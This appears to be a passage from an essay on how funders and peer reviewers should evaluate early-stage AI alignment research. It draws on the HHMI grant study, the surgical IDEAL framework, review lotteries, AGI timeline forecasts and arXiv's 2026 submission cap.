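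The extra failures make it less likely that HHMI simply picked better scientists, since better scientists should not fail more often. The two groups' results stayed close for about three years and diverged only after four or five. A funder who compared the programmes after three years could easily have concluded that the longer grants were a waste.

This is some of the best available evidence that a funder can be too strict too early, but it has several limits:

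- Nobody assigned the grants at random, and the HHMI committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new.
- HHMI investigators had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar.
- The programme combined long grants, freedom, good feedback and a gentle first review, so the study can't isolate the effect of leniency.
- Everyone in the study was already unusually successful, and the detailed feedback took up a lot of eminent scientists' time.

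Citations are also a proxy, and they may be a worse one in alignment than in biology. Experiments on mice will show a biologist that a gene-altering technique doesn't work, but an alignment theorist could spend five well-funded years on a popular definition that turns out to be useless. HHMI's arrangement is therefore safer to copy where experiments can expose a mistake, or where the funder has reviewers who are able and willing to look for one.

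### Stages of evidence in surgery

Surgeons have had to work out what should happen between a first attempt and a strict test. A surgeon's early attempts at a new operation are often slower and less successful than later ones, and the operation itself keeps changing. A randomised trial then would compare a clumsy version of the new operation with a polished version of the old one. But if surgeons wait until the new operation is popular, they may be so convinced of its benefits that they refuse to assign patients at random.

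In 2009 a group of surgeons and methodologists proposed the IDEAL framework in *The Lancet*. The name stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study, and each stage calls for different evidence. The last column below, which is not part of the framework, suggests a rough equivalent in alignment research.

| Stage | Evidence in surgery | Possible equivalent in alignment |
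|---|---|---|
| Idea | A report on the first patient or first few patients | A clear argument or demonstration, with the cases where it fails |
| Development | Every case in order, with each change to the technique | A record of every version tried, including the ones dropped |
| Exploration | A larger study by several surgeons, who agree on what the operation is and how to measure success | Use by other teams, with well-tuned baselines and agreed test models |
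| Assessment | Usually a randomised trial against the standard treatment | A test fixed in advance, on flaws the inventors have not seen |
| Long-term study | A registry that can reveal rare or late harm | Monitoring after a model's release |

The early stages have standards too. A surgeon who has operated on ten patients can't show that the operation beats the usual one, but can report all ten cases, including those that went badly. Reporting every case would have helped with several problems in machine learning. For example, if inventors of defences had been required to list every attack that worked on earlier versions, reviewers would have had a better idea of which attacks to try next. Under the framework, surgeons also work towards agreeing on a measure during exploration, whereas a conference that demands a benchmark score from every paper assumes that researchers already agree on one.

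IDEAL is a set of recommendations, so it is not evidence that stages lead to better choices. Surgery also has the advantage that researchers can eventually observe whether patients recover. Alignment researchers cannot run the last two stages for a failure that could occur only in a future model, so a method aimed at such a failure might have to remain at the exploration stage indefinitely, and its users should know that.

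Surgery also differs from alignment research in that an untested operation can injure the first patient, so surgeons need safeguards from the beginning. An untested alignment idea mostly risks money and time until somebody relies on it. The standard should therefore depend on how people use a method as well as how old it is. A funder should be patient with a three-month-old auditing tool, but if a company wants to use that tool as a reason to release a model, it needs the evidence required at the assessment stage.

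### Changing how reviewers choose

Lotfi and colleagues propose protecting exploratory work by using several sets of review criteria at once. A conference might rank papers once by novelty and once by benchmark performance, then accept the best from each list, so that a new approach with poor scores could still get in. They mention the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as a partial example, because it judges papers on significance and correctness without requiring better benchmark results.

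The calculation from the start of this section gives a rough idea of the benefit and drawback of independent judgments. Suppose five funders judge an agenda independently, each with q = 0.3 and r = 0.1. The chance that at least one of them supports a sound agenda is 83%, compared with 30% if all five use the same test and get the same result. But the chance that at least one supports an unsound agenda also rises, from 10% to 41%. If one agenda in ten is sound, the share of supported agendas that are sound falls from 25% to 18%.

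That is probably a good trade for small grants and a bad one for large ones. It also works only if the judges make different mistakes. Two lists with different names help little if the same tired reviewers fill in both and prefer familiar work each time.

Lotfi and colleagues would also choose at random among papers that clear a basic threshold and are nearly equal in quality. They argue that reviewers who are short of time rely on whatever is easy to check, such as benchmark scores, so they all err in the same direction. Some research funders already use partial lotteries. A lottery does almost no harm where reviewers can't tell two proposals apart. It could help a paper close to the threshold, like the one on adversarial networks, which one reviewer thought might not be quite strong enough, but it can't help an idea that every reviewer marks far below the threshold.

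Another advantage of a lottery, which may matter more, is that it creates two groups of proposals that differ only by chance. A funder can follow both groups to see what the losing proposals would have been worth. This would reveal false rejections, which hardly any other evidence in this field can do. To learn about the stranger ideas as well, the funder would have to include in the lottery a few proposals that reviewers had clearly turned down.

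Another suggestion is to treat disagreement among reviewers as a sign of promise. An idea that some experts love and others dismiss may challenge assumptions that the field has not settled, or it may just be badly explained. Open Philanthropy's experience with MIRI is consistent with either, so disagreement seems a good reason to ask for another review but a weak reason to fund the work.

Finally, Lotfi and colleagues want protected venues and funding for work that does badly on the usual measures. They expect the objection that this could shelter unproductive research, and they admit that nobody can reliably tell a neglected breakthrough from work that deserves its neglect. Protected work would still have to excel by some criterion, such as rigour or conceptual clarity. Support would last for a limited time, and someone would later check how the work turned out.

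They do not say how long the period should be, so Feyerabend's complaint about Lakatos applies to them too. In their own example, long short-term memory dates from 1997, and they describe it as still invisible to the usual metrics in 2003. Five years of protection would have run out before then. The idea survived because the paper existed and a few people kept using it, which takes far fewer resources than a protected programme. For many ideas, a good public record and one or two interested researchers may be enough.

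### Working against a deadline

Capecchi's reviewers could afford to be wrong for four years. Alignment researchers may have a deadline, because work that matures after the systems it was meant for is worth much less. If t is the chance that an agenda produces something useful in time, the condition for continuing becomes

s × t × V > C

People disagree widely about t because they disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) in 2047. Part of the gap comes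 from the definitions, since the panel's milestone sounds considerably harder to reach, but much of it is probably real disagreement.

Someone who shares Legg's view might give an agenda that needs ten years a 10% chance of being in time, and someone who shares the panel's might give it 80%. A funder who finds both views equally plausible would use the average, 45%. With V = 20 and C = 1 as before, the agenda now needs an 11% chance of being sound to be worth funding, instead of 5%. An untested agenda, at 10%, is just below that threshold, and one that fails the early test, at 8%, is also below it. One that passes, at 25%, is still worth funding.

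The deadline makes the early test decisive without making it more accurate. The funder could otherwise ignore the result, but now has to act on it and will reject 70% of the sound agendas. That can still be the right decision, but losing so many sound agendas is a strong reason to look for a better early test or a quicker version of the agenda.

Zollman's trade-off between speed and reliability gets harder for the same reason. A field with thirty years can let a few people pursue an unpopular approach, but one with three years has to concentrate its effort sooner and will have less time to recover if it chooses wrong. Nobody knows how long this field has, and funding work for only one date would require a very confident forecast. It therefore makes sense to fund some work that would produce results within two years and some that would need fifteen.

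AI agents make t harder to estimate. If they can do a year of experiments in a week, an agenda that needs ten years of human work may need far less calendar time. So far this speedup applies mostly to problems with a clear score. An agenda whose researchers are still arguing about definitions is at a disadvantage under a short deadline, both because it has more work left and because agents may not speed that work up much.

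A deadline doesn't lower the standard for relying on a method. If the only available audit is untested, it is as likely to miss a flaw when the model is due for release next month as when release is ten years away. DeepMind's two-week limit on open-ended projects is a decision about how to spend researchers' time, which is very different from a decision to shorten safety tests to two weeks.

### When there are too many papers

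Leniency also takes more of reviewers' time when there are more papers to read. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Its staff and volunteer moderators faced almost 9,000 support tickets in that last month alone. Since 1 October 2026 it has limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that people could once write papers only so fast, and that AI has put this limit in doubt. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out better rules.

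According to Gault (2026), the server is receiving more thin papers, more studies split into several articles and more dense text written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many of the weak papers, and that these papers can delay good ones by days or weeks.

When many weak papers are submitted, p falls, and passing any given test becomes weaker evidence that a paper is sound. The best test in the table above has q = 0.9 and r = 0.1. If one paper in ten is sound, half of those that pass this test are sound. If only one in fifty is sound, that share falls to about 16%. Reviewers then have to be stricter just to maintain the quality of what they accept, and they have less time for each paper.

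A cap on the number of submissions doesn't require moderators to judge whether an idea is promising, so in that respect it is better for unusual work than a higher bar would be. But Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit. An author with one safe paper and two odd ones may well hold back an odd one. Avasthi's main objection is that how fast science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, instead of on how much science people are doing. That is true, but volunteers' time is limited with or without a cap, and without one the delays would fall on careful authors as well as careless ones.

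An earlier arXiv rule probably matters more for young alignment agendas. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting position papers and review articles in computer science unless they had already been through peer review. A theorist who has only an argument is much more likely to write a position paper than someone with a benchmark result. The damage is limited because alignment researchers also publish on forums and their own websites. But readers who rely on arXiv will now see fewer unreviewed arguments, and about as many papers reporting small benchmark improvements as before.

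Reviewers could save time by starting with quick tests of necessary conditions, such as the randomisation test for saliency maps. On these tests q is high even for a young agenda, so a failure is informative. Authors could run such a test themselves in an afternoon and include the result, so that reviewers don't have to guess it.
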